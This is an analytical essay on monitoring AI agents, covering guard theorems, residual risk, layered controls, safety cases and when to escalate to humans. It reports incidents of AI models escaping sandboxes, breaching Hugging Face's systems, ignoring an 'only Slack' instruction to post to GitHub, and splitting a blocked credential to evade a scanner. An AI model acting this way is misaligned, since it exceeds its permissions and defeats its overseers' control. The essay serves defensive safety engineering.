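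| Further condition | The filter cannot see inside the model | Neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure of harm |

The condition on prompt filters describes common practice fairly well. Companies usually want a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects, and Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4, a widely known guard model, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The result applies less clearly to the internal monitor that OpenAI described in March, which is itself a reasoning model. The 2025 version has further theorems that also cover slower prompt filters, but in those the model cooperates with the malicious user through cryptographic keys.

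The result on outputs concerns harm that is hard to assess. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The harder cases they have in mind include a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. The harm appears only when someone carries out the plan, and neither the model nor the filter can predict that far ahead.

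Both theorems prove that a bad model exists, but not that any model on the market is like it. In 2025 Ball and colleagues conceded that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that an outside party who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever the model is like inside, and that one counterexample rules out such a filter. This is a good reply to a supplier who promises a universal filter, but it does not support their broader conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety, unless safety means a worst-case guarantee.

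They also conclude that auditors should have access to a model's internals. OpenAI's activation probes already use such access, so the theorems do not cover them or establish how well they work.

### Restricting programs, accepting errors and blocking when in doubt

A company can avoid the halting problem by restricting what its agent may run. Suppose the wholesale firm ends every script after 60 seconds. The guard then only has to check whether a script makes a forbidden payment in that time, which it can do by running the script in isolation for 60 seconds. But the test run must use the same inputs as the real one, and a script that reads incoming mail may behave differently an hour later. Requiring a particular format for scripts would not help if the format still allowed any computation.

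Alfonseca and colleagues answer that such restrictions cannot contain a superintelligence, because the problems people would want it to solve, such as epidemics and climate change, require unrestricted programs and input from the whole world. That may be true of their hypothetical machine, but it is no reason to give an office agent that extracts delivery schedules an unrestricted programming language.

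Another reply is that errors, though unavoidable, can still be rare, which the theorem allows. Amer and colleagues show this by constructing a guard that works for any policy and any fixed pattern of use. The guard has a finite list of texts that accounts for more than 99% of what the model produces. It passes the permitted texts on the list and blocks everything else. It therefore never passes a forbidden text, and it blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time.

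Somebody still has to know the right verdict for every text on the list, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can supply the verdicts for every possible list. The 1% figure also holds only while the pattern of use stays the same. An attacker looks for outputs that the guard misjudges, however rare they are in ordinary traffic, and this affects the expected loss. Even so, the construction shows that guards can be useful even when a policy is undecidable. The theorem is compatible with error rates like those Anthropic measured for Claude Code, but cannot be used to predict them.

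Evans (2017) similarly argues, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, that impossibility in theory is a reason to redefine the problem and aim for methods that work well in practice. Cohen had already suggested setting a threshold for reporting unusual events, and accepting some missed viruses and many false alarms in order to catch a large number of viruses. Cohen also warned that an attacker who knows the threshold can make the virus work within it. This applies equally to the firm's threshold of 0.8.

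The most cautious reply is to block whatever the guard cannot clear, which can eliminate missed harm. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a mathematical proof that it obeys the policy. A simple checker can verify the proof mechanically before the program runs. The checker doesn't have to solve the halting problem because it blocks any program without a valid proof, even if the program is harmless.

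For an undecidable policy, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. How much this matters in practice depends on the value of those outputs, which the theorem does not measure. They might all be curiosities like the Goldbach script. They might also include the contaminated-product warning, which contains customers' order details and which the firm's agent has to send to outside addresses. Amer and colleagues object to treating over-blocking as automatically safe, since withholding a warning or a remedy can itself cause harm.

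### When the written policy is not the harm

The argument so far takes the policy as given. Amer and colleagues stress that a policy becomes a definite set only once somebody specifies it, and that enforcing it perfectly does not show that the right set was specified. A monitor that enforced the firm's rules exactly would still miss the forged invoice in the haulier example, because paying it broke none of those rules.

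Adding rules narrows this gap but does not close it. Schneider observes that several monitors running together enforce exactly the combination of their policies. If the firm adds 500 rules and enforces each one perfectly, it can be sure that none of the 500 forbidden things happened. To conclude that no harm happened, it would also have to show that every possible harm breaks at least one of the rules. No monitor can show this, because it only compares actions with its rules.

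Even a simple rule may fail to express what its author meant. Schneider discusses a policy that no program may send a message after it has read a file. The formal version refers to an operation called Send, so it matches the intention only if Send covers every way of getting a message out. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For the office agent, they might include sharing a link to a document or writing a customer's details into the title of a calendar invitation. Engineers can look for omissions by deriving consequences from the formal rule or trying it on test scenarios. Correcting each omission improves the rule, but engineers have no complete formal description of the intention to check it against.

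A policy can also forbid too much, as Cohen's definition of a virus did when it included compilers. Suppose the firm wants a guarantee that its guard blocks everything forbidden and never withholds a permitted message that somebody urgently needs. If any permitted message might be urgently needed, the guard must pass all of them while blocking everything else, which is impossible for an undecidable policy when every text is a possible output. Amer and colleagues note that a weaker guarantee may be achievable, because several messages can often serve the same need. For instance, the firm could promise that the guard will always pass a fixed recall notice containing no customer data.

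## The case for stating the risk that remains

A firm that can't rule out harm still has to decide whether to let its agent work. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power make the same kind of decision by estimating the remaining risk, stating the conditions under which the estimate holds, and naming the person who accepts the risk. Amer and colleagues recommend something similar, based on their theorem. When a rule depends on what an output means or causes, they would replace "the system never does X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

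### Residual risk and the person who accepts it

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers how international standards should treat safety, defines residual risk as the risk that remains after people have taken measures to reduce it. Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies this vocabulary to the most capable AI models. A developer first tries to remove a hazard altogether. If that is impossible, the developer makes the harm less likely or less severe and documents the risk that is left. A "risk owner" then accepts that risk or puts more resources into reducing it.

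British safety regulation requires the risk owner to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose forged invoices cost the wholesale firm about 4,000 euros a year. Phoning every supplier who changes bank details would cost 500 euros in staff time and prevent half the loss, so the firm should make the calls. It would not have to spend 60,000 euros on a second reviewing model that would prevent another 300 euros of losses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring in practice at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

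The test is harder to apply to catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They suggest that the British principle eases this problem, but no expense is disproportionate to an infinite loss. Before applying the principle, somebody has to decide what probability of catastrophe is tolerable, and the principle does not specify one.

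Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those they cannot eliminate, and inform the organisations that use the system. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not say what level is acceptable. Article 14 covers human oversight separately.

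These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The office agent would probably fall outside Article 9, because paying invoices is not a listed use.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Feakins and colleagues propose that affected parties, including users and regulators, help decide how much risk to tolerate. The difference matters when the harm falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how much risk OpenAI accepted before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

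### How many harmful runs still do harm

Suppose the office agent carries out 100 harmful runs and the monitor flags 90 of them. One flag in five arrives after the damage, so staff stop 72 runs in time. The other 28 do harm, 10 because the monitor missed them and 18 because it flagged them too late, even though the monitor's sensitivity is 90%.

If *s* is the sensitivity and *l* is the share of flags that come too late, the share of harmful runs that do harm is 1 − *s*(1 − *l*). Raising the sensitivity to 95% would reduce the 28 to 24. Halving the share of late flags would instead reduce it to 19, so this firm would gain more from a faster response than from a better detector. If a fifth of the harmful runs took place on a server the monitor doesn't cover, about 42 would do harm.

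To turn this count into a risk, the firm also needs to know how often harmful runs occur and how much harm each one does. Twenty-eight misfiled documents may matter less than one leaked customer list. If the firm gives the agent twice as much of the same work, it should expect twice as much harm, even though the monitor's error rates stay the same.

If each step took the full time allowed under OpenAI's published targets, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop research jobs. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj,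 2026), a job can produce no further output more than 35 seconds after the instruction to stop it.

Even the first sign can come late. NDTV Profit reports that for the most advanced training runs and for staff use of Codex, the reviewing model checks an agent's work at the end of each turn, or when the agent condenses its earlier work to make room. A long turn can therefore go unreviewed for some time, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

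Whether an alert comes too late depends on the harm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the point at which they had breached Hugging Face's systems. An alert at that time could have prevented the breach but not the escape. A 30-minute delay would be far too long for a payment, so the firm needs a separate estimate of late flags for each hazard.

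### Layers that miss the same cases

Suppose the firm has three layers of control, any of which can stop a harmful run, and each misses 10% of harmful runs. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful runs get past all three.

Now suppose that 2% of harmful runs are invisible to all three layers, perhaps because the agent uses a tool that writes nothing to the log. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 8.2% of the remaining 98%. The harmful runs that get through are the invisible 2% plus about 0.05% (0.98 × 0.082³) from the rest, for a total of about 2%. This is about twenty times the figure for independent misses.

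| Number of layers | Harmful runs missed by all, if misses are independent | Harmful runs missed by all, if 2% are invisible to every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

With independent misses, a fourth layer removes nine-tenths of the remaining misses. With the shared blind spot, it removes almost nothing.

Testing each layer separately would not show the firm which column it is in. If each of the three layers misses 10% of harmful runs, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from zero, if another layer catches every run that one misses, to 10%, if they all miss the same runs. To find out, the firm has to put the same harmful cases through every layer and count those that all three miss. In 1,000 cases, it would expect about one if misses are independent and about 20 with the shared blind spot. The test still covers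 only harms that somebody thought to include.

Layers tend to miss the same things when they depend on the same information. The payment rule, the classifier and the reviewing model all missed the forged invoice because none of them had the haulier's real account number. Comparing the account number with the one on earlier invoices would add new information, while a second reviewing model that reads the same e-mail may add very little.

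The arrangement of the layers matters too. Their miss rates can be multiplied together only if each layer can act on a run that the others have passed. The layers in OpenAI's October system mostly cannot do this, because they work as successive filters.

### What an adversary costs

An average miss rate predicts losses poorly when somebody is searching for the misses. Amer and colleagues express this with three quantities. Let α be the probability that an adversary is behind a given use of the system, σ the probability that this adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. A share ασ of all uses then results in a loss of at least λ each, so if no other use has a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ.

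Suppose the office agent handles 30,000 invoices a year and one in 2,000 is a forgery, for a total of 15 forgeries. The guard passes one forgery in five, so the firm pays three. Each costs at least 900 euros, because a fraudster who knows about the 1,000-euro rule will ask for slightly less. The expected loss is at least 2,700 euros a year, or 9 cents per invoice. If the guard never blocks a genuine invoice, it is wrong on only three of the 30,000, so the firm could truthfully call it 99.99% accurate even though it lets through a fifth of the forgeries.

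The three quantities are assumptions, not results of Amer and colleagues' theorem. The bound also holds for policies that an algorithm can decide. The value of σ may rise as an attacker learns. An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

The result is also only a lower bound on the loss, and the true loss may be far higher. The risk owner can use it to conclude that a risk is too large to accept, but needs an upper bound to conclude that the risk is small enough.

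### Limiting the damage without detecting it

Permissions can set such a limit. The firm could build the payment tool so that the agent can spend no more than 3,000 euros a week across all accounts without a person's approval. The agent then can't lose more than that in a week through this tool, however many forged invoices the monitors miss. Removing a permission can eliminate a hazard entirely, since an agent with no access to customer records can't e-mail them to anyone.

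Narrow permissions depend on people knowing in advance what the agent needs, the tool enforcing the limit, and the agent having no other route to the bank. They also depend on somebody eventually noticing repeated losses, because a fraudster who takes 2,900 euros every week stays under the limit and takes about 150,000 euros in a year.

Isolation limits what an agent can reach if it misbehaves. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict a model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI designed the network controls so that compromising one job or service would not be enough to gain unauthorised internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

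All this assumes that no model can find a gap in the barriers before the testers do. The model that reached the internet in September found a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models and resumed it on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* (OpenAI has introduced the Control Room system).

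Isolation also becomes less practical as an agent becomes more useful. The office agent has to send e-mails and pay suppliers, so the firm can't cut it off from the outside world. OpenAI similarly relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, then gives more weight to alignment (making models behave as intended) and controls in the surrounding system when models gain wider access.

The firm can also make some actions reversible. It could hold each payment for 24 hours before releasing it and keep deleted files for 30 days. In the earlier example, if staff could undo the damage in 12 of the 18 runs flagged too late, the number that do lasting harm would fall from 28 to 16. But someone has to discover the error within that time. A haulier may not complain about an unpaid invoice for several weeks, long after a fraudster has received the money. Some actions can't be reversed, such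 as sending customers' phone numbers to a stranger.

### What a safety case for monitoring must establish

A firm could combine these estimates and limits in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for advanced AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, though it may still be able to cause harm.

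For the office agent, the argument might consist of these claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor receives every payment and e-mail | The firm's logs match the bank's and the mail server's records | The agent gains a tool that writes no log |
| The signals cover the harms that matter | Accounts and warehouse staff helped list the hazards | A loss that broke no rule, like the forged invoice |
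| The monitor flags at least 90% of harmful runs | Staged attacks and replays of past incidents | A new model, or an attacker who knows the signals |
| Four flags in five arrive in time | Timed drills, including at night | Staff switch off night-time alerts |
| All layers together miss no more than 2% | A test that puts the same cases through every layer | A new way of hiding harm from all of them |
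| Unapproved payments cannot exceed 3,000 euros a week | Attempts to get past the payment tool's limit | A second route to the bank |

A claim needs an argument connecting it to the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that offers only evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. If the firm's monitor flags 280 of 300 staged attacks, the firm still has to argue that the staged attacks resemble the harmful runs it expects in use, which is the hardest part of estimating sensitivity.

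Feakins and colleagues also object to safety cases that cover only the decision to release a system. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the test planes did not crash. A safety case should therefore begin with development and continue until the system is retired.

OpenAI has begun to adopt the method. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In these runs, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

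OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They recommend keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity and automatically pausing a run before it causes harm. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external use. This gap is the opposite of the one Feakins and colleagues criticise.

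*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training), by 卜, gives the fullest account of the review process. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If somebody discovers a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run. The guidelines also call for monitoring that catches a high share of known types of misbehaviour. Other controls must deal with unknown types, so a safety case built on the guidelines would still need an argument about what happens when the monitor misses misbehaviour of an unknown type.

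OpenAI's October account of its monitoring system described tests that could supply evidence for a safety case, though the account was not a safety case itself. The tests included replays of recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and attempts by testers to defeat the system. In November OpenAI linked safety cases to its technical controls. Any research job that runs a model as an agent must now have an approved safety case, as Raj reports. Before the job can produce output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

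Outsiders will examine part of the argument. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another. If monitors could not detect the reasoning, finding no attempts would be much weaker evidence that none took place.

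Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

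### Paper safety

Safety engineers have long worried that a safety case can create false confidence. People who want a system approved may write one to justify a decision they have already made, and a reviewer may assume the system is safe because the argument is well organised. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety". They discuss a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

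A firm could report honest test results for three monitoring layers, multiply their miss rates and conclude that only 0.1% of harmful runs get through. Every measurement would be correct, but the conclusion could be wrong by a factor of twenty because nobody had tested whether the layers miss runs independently.

Feakins and colleagues reply that paper safety results from using the method badly. They argue that a proper safety case grows out of risk management that starts with identifying hazards, and that its purpose is to collect evidence throughout development. Writing the argument down also helps people find gaps in it, because they can question assumptions that would otherwise stay in an engineer's head. For example, a reviewer who sees "misses are independent" listed as an assumption can ask for a test that would check it.

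That answers the claim that safety cases inevitably replace evidence with paperwork, but it does not show that AI companies will use them well. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a worked example but don't test whether it leads to better decisions. They also expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for AI because its behaviour is uncertain. OpenAI's dissenting reports and vetoes are sensible precautions against a document that only supports the conclusion its authors want, but the dissenters and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model.

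## The case for sending uncertain cases to people

A monitor that can only allow or block actions must do one or the other even when the case is doubtful. Escalation lets it pass those cases to a person to decide. Supporters of escalation want software to settle the clear cases and staff to spend their time on cases where a human decision is likely to change the outcome.

Escalation also helps with undecidable policies, for which an ordinary guard makes infinitely many errors, by the theorem about guards. A guard that may return "unsure" can be right every time it returns "block" or "pass", but for the same reason it must return "unsure" on infinitely many texts. An employee who receives the Goldbach script can't settle Goldbach's conjecture either, but can refuse the script and ask the agent for a simpler one.

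The idea is much older than language models. In 1970 Chow worked out when a recognition program should decline to classify an input. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates the result, now known as Chow's rule: reject an input when the expected loss from classifying it is at least the loss from rejecting it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule for two classes as a pair of thresholds. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the program answers "yes" above a probability of 80%, answers "no" below 20%, and rejects everything in between.

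### When a review is worth its cost

For an office agent, the two errors rarely cost the same. Suppose that letting a harmful action through costs the wholesale firm 10,000 euros, blocking a harmless one costs 50 euros in lost work, and having an employee review an action costs 5 euros. Suppose also that the reviewer is never wrong. If *p* is the probability that an action is harmful, the expected costs are:

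- 10,000*p* for allowing it
- 50(1 − *p*) for blocking it
- 5 for sending it to the reviewer, whatever *p* is

Allowing is cheaper than reviewing when 10,000*p* is less than 5, which means *p* is below 0.05%. Blocking is cheaper than reviewing when 50(1 − *p*) is less than 5, which means *p* is above 90%. Cases between the two thresholds should go to a person.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest |
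|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 50.00 | 5.00 | Allow |
| 0.2% | 20.00 | 49.90 | 5.00 | Review |
| 5% | 500.00 | 47.50 | 5.00 | Review |
| 50% | 5,000.00 | 25.00 | 5.00 | Review |
| 95% | 9,500.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | Block |

Without a reviewer, the firm would do best to allow actions with less than about a 0.5% chance of being harmful and block the rest. At 0.5%, either choice costs nearly 50 euros on average, so a 5-euro review saves the most there. The lower threshold for review is so low because a miss costs 2,000 times as much as a review. Even an action with a 1% chance of being harmful is worth checking.

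More generally, if a miss costs *m*, a wrong block costs *b* and a review costs *r*, review is the cheapest option between the thresholds *r*/*m* and 1 − *r*/*b*. With the example's costs, the thresholds meet when a review costs about 49.75 euros, and above that price review is never the cheapest option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) gives a looser condition, that a rejection must cost more than a correct prediction and less than an error. Reviewers also make mistakes, which narrows the range in which review is worthwhile.

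### Why the probabilities have to be right

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. A monitor is calibrated if, among the actions to which it assigns a 2% chance of harm, about 2% are harmful. The firm's malicious-code score may not be calibrated, because a classifier can rank the worst scripts at the top even when its scores are far from the actual rates of harm.

Suppose a monitor assigns each of 10,000 payments a 0.02% probability of being harmful. If that is correct, about two are harmful, and allowing them all costs 20,000 euros, less than the 50,000 it would cost to review them. If the true rate is 0.5%, about 50 are harmful and allowing them all costs 500,000. An error of less than half a percentage point in the monitor's estimate would therefore lead to the wrong choice.

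Chow assumed that the exact probabilities were known, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were significantly wrong. However, applying the rule only requires knowing which side of a threshold a case falls on. The firm would send an action to a person whether its probability was 5% or 50%, so mistaking one for the other does no harm.

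Accuracy matters most near the lower threshold, where it is hardest to check. To be 95% confident that a group of actions has a harm rate below 0.05%, the firm would have to examine about 6,000 of them and find none harmful.

One way to avoid this problem is to set thresholds by how many cases people can review. *LEASH* (2026), a method for passing computer tasks from a weaker agent to a stronger one, sets its thresholds so that it escalates a chosen fraction of a reference set of tasks. One gate checks at the start whether the wording of a task is ambiguous, and another checks at each later step whether the agent is likely to fail. The gates use only the ranking of the scores, so the scores don't have to be true probabilities. If the firm's staff can review 40 of the agent's 1,000 daily actions, they can take the 40 with the highest scores. But the forty-first may also have a far higher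 chance of harm than 0.05%, and limited review capacity doesn't justify accepting that risk.

Language models are not yet reliable at deciding when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) examined whether models carry out their own decisions or pass them to a person, and found them miscalibrated and inconsistent. Their behaviour also varied substantially between models, so a firm that replaces the model behind its agent should retest when the agent escalates.

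### Whom to ask, and what to ask them

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, regardless of who receives the case. Research on learning to defer takes the recipient into account. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues presented deferral in 2018 as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and models. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag developed methods for learning the prediction and the decision to defer together.

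The best policy therefore does not always defer the cases about which the model is most uncertain, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If the firm's monitor is very uncertain about a script, sending it to an accounts clerk who can't read code is of little use. The same clerk may be more helpful with an invoice about which the monitor is only slightly uncertain, because the clerk may know at once that the haulier never bills in advance.

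Often the agent needs only an answer from a person to continue. Suppose an employee tells it to send the new price list to "our customers", and the file store contains both current and former customers. The agent can't find out which group the employee meant by searching, so it should ask. It should not ask the employee how large an attachment the mail server accepts, because the employee may not know and the agent can look it up. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends asking the question whose answer would most help settle the decision, even if the agent is more uncertain about something else.

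### Triggers other than a score

A firm can also escalate a case because of what kind of case it is, whatever probability the monitor assigns to it.

The most obvious trigger for human review is an irreversible action. The firm could require a person to approve the first payment to any new account, since it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. A person would then have seen the forged haulier's invoice, but to detect the forgery they would still have had to phone the haulier on a number already on file, because nothing in the invoice itself looked wrong.

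Disagreement between monitors is another reason to send a case to a person. If the classifier scores a script 0.03 and the reviewing model flags it as malicious, one of them is mistaken, and averaging the two would hide the conflict. Agreement is less informative, since two monitors that read the same text may make the same mistake.

An unfamiliar task deserves attention even when its score is low. If the office agent completes a customs declaration for the first time, the firm has no record of similar runs to check the score against. The classifier may give a low score because its training examples contained nothing comparable.

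Finally, the instruction may not make clear what the agent is authorised to do. "Sort out the late payments" could mean listing them, sending reminders or paying them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which instructions conflicted. OpenAI had told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark were to submit them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. Most people would say that the word "only" had settled the question, but a rule that escalated conflicting instructions could still have sent it to a person before anything became public. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later records built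 on it.

The payment tool or the monitor should apply these triggers wherever possible. If the agent alone decides when to ask a person, the firm is relying on the same judgement it wanted that person to check.

### Approval before an action and review after it

OpenAI's developer documentation recommends human approval for consequential actions because monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. But waiting for approval delays the work. Let *d* be the cost of that delay, and *u* the share of the harm that staff could still undo if they reviewed the action later. Approval beforehand is better when 10,000*p*(1 − *u*) is greater than *d*.

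If a payment has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and waiting for approval costs 2 euros, the firm should ask first unless it could later recover at least 80% of the loss, which is optimistic for a transfer to a fraudster. But staff can move a misfiled document back later with almost no loss, so there is little reason to make the agent wait before filing it.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* similarly argues that deferral can recover the most before the agent commits itself, and may recover less as side effects accumulate. An early warning can therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate late one. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the choice of when to escalate as a stopping problem. The agent keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and escalates when the estimate falls below a threshold that changes during the task. In a first test,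 where a small coding model passed work to a larger one, escalating during the work gave better results than deciding afterwards at the same cost. This only modestly supports asking people early, because a person takes longer than a model to answer and has to catch up on what the agent has done.

The same long-running OpenAI model showed a weakness in approving actions one at a time. After a scanner blocked an access credential, the model split it into two fragments, disguised them and joined them again when the program ran. An employee who saw each step separately might have approved them all. OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the session as a whole and can pause it. The user can then look at what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false.

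In the version for outside developers, a false alarm is more expensive. OpenAI provides no general way to resume a conversation that its monitor has stopped. It advises developers not to retry the work automatically, and to have the person responsible compare the agent's actions with the intended task. This raises *b* in the cost rule, so the probability of harm should be higher before the monitor stops the work without asking a person. If a wrong stop costs 200 euros instead of 50, the upper threshold rises from 90% to 97.5%.

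### When nobody answers

If the reviewer is asleep, the agent can only continue or stop. On the costs above, it should continue when the probability of harm is below about 0.5% and stop when it is higher. That calculation assumes the timing of harm is unrelated to whether a reviewer is available. But if the firm lets payments through after an hour without a reply, a fraudster has a good reason to send invoices on Friday night.

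Stopping can do damage too. If the agent stops after cancelling one haulier but before booking another, the goods stay in the warehouse. The firm needs to choose a default for each type of work. For example, the agent could hold payments until Monday but complete a half-finished booking with a haulier from an approved list.

US senator John Kennedy has compared an emergency stop for AI to the cord that cuts a jet ski's engine when the rider falls off, according to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (Everyone is asking for a button to switch off AI, 2026). The cord works without anyone having to decide to stop the engine. Infobae adds that this type of brake also stops work for false alarms, whereas one that waits for a person takes as long as that person does.

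OpenAI's rule of 18 August 2026 lies between the two. When OpenAI's monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue. But the rule relies on people to carry out the pause and does not provide for an automatic stop if nobody responds to the page.

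Its weakness showed on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet. By Infobae's account, the model received its first reply from outside at 9:50, the system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run by about 10:35 unless they had shown that the alert was false. They stopped it by hand at 12:34. An automatic stop should have ended the run much earlier, but it failed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Paging the reviewer sooner would have made little difference, because the reviewer saw the alert within minutes. Control Room has since made stopping a job much faster, but a person or a monitor still has to give the instruction.

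In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". This is a reason to pause the agent first and ask a person afterwards, at least where a pause causes little disruption and the work can resume.

### What Article 14 requires

European law will require human oversight for some AI systems, but it does not prescribe this decision rule. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both. Like Article 9, Article 14 does not apply yet.

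The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

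A stop button alone is not enough, because an agent that halts between cancelling one booking and making the next may not be in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they consider this requirement disproportionate.

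The article does not require a person to approve each action, and it sets no probability above which a case must go to a person. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and the organisations that use their systems. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but awareness alone may not stop an employee from approving whatever the agent proposes.

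### Harmful cases that look safe

Escalation helps only if something marks a case as uncertain. If the monitor gives a harmful action a score below the lower threshold and no other trigger applies, no person sees it, so the reviewer's skill makes no difference.

Suppose the office agent carries out 100,000 actions a year, of which 50 are harmful. The monitor scores 95,000 actions below 0.05%, and 30 of the harmful ones are among them. A perfect reviewer can stop at most the other 20. The 30 that go unreviewed cost the firm 300,000 euros.

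This can happen even if the monitor is perfectly calibrated. Thirty harmful actions in 95,000 is a rate of about 0.03%, so the rule correctly lets all 95,000 through, because reviewing them would cost 475,000 euros to prevent a loss of 300,000. If the monitor is poorly calibrated, the losses can be far greater than those the firm knowingly accepted.

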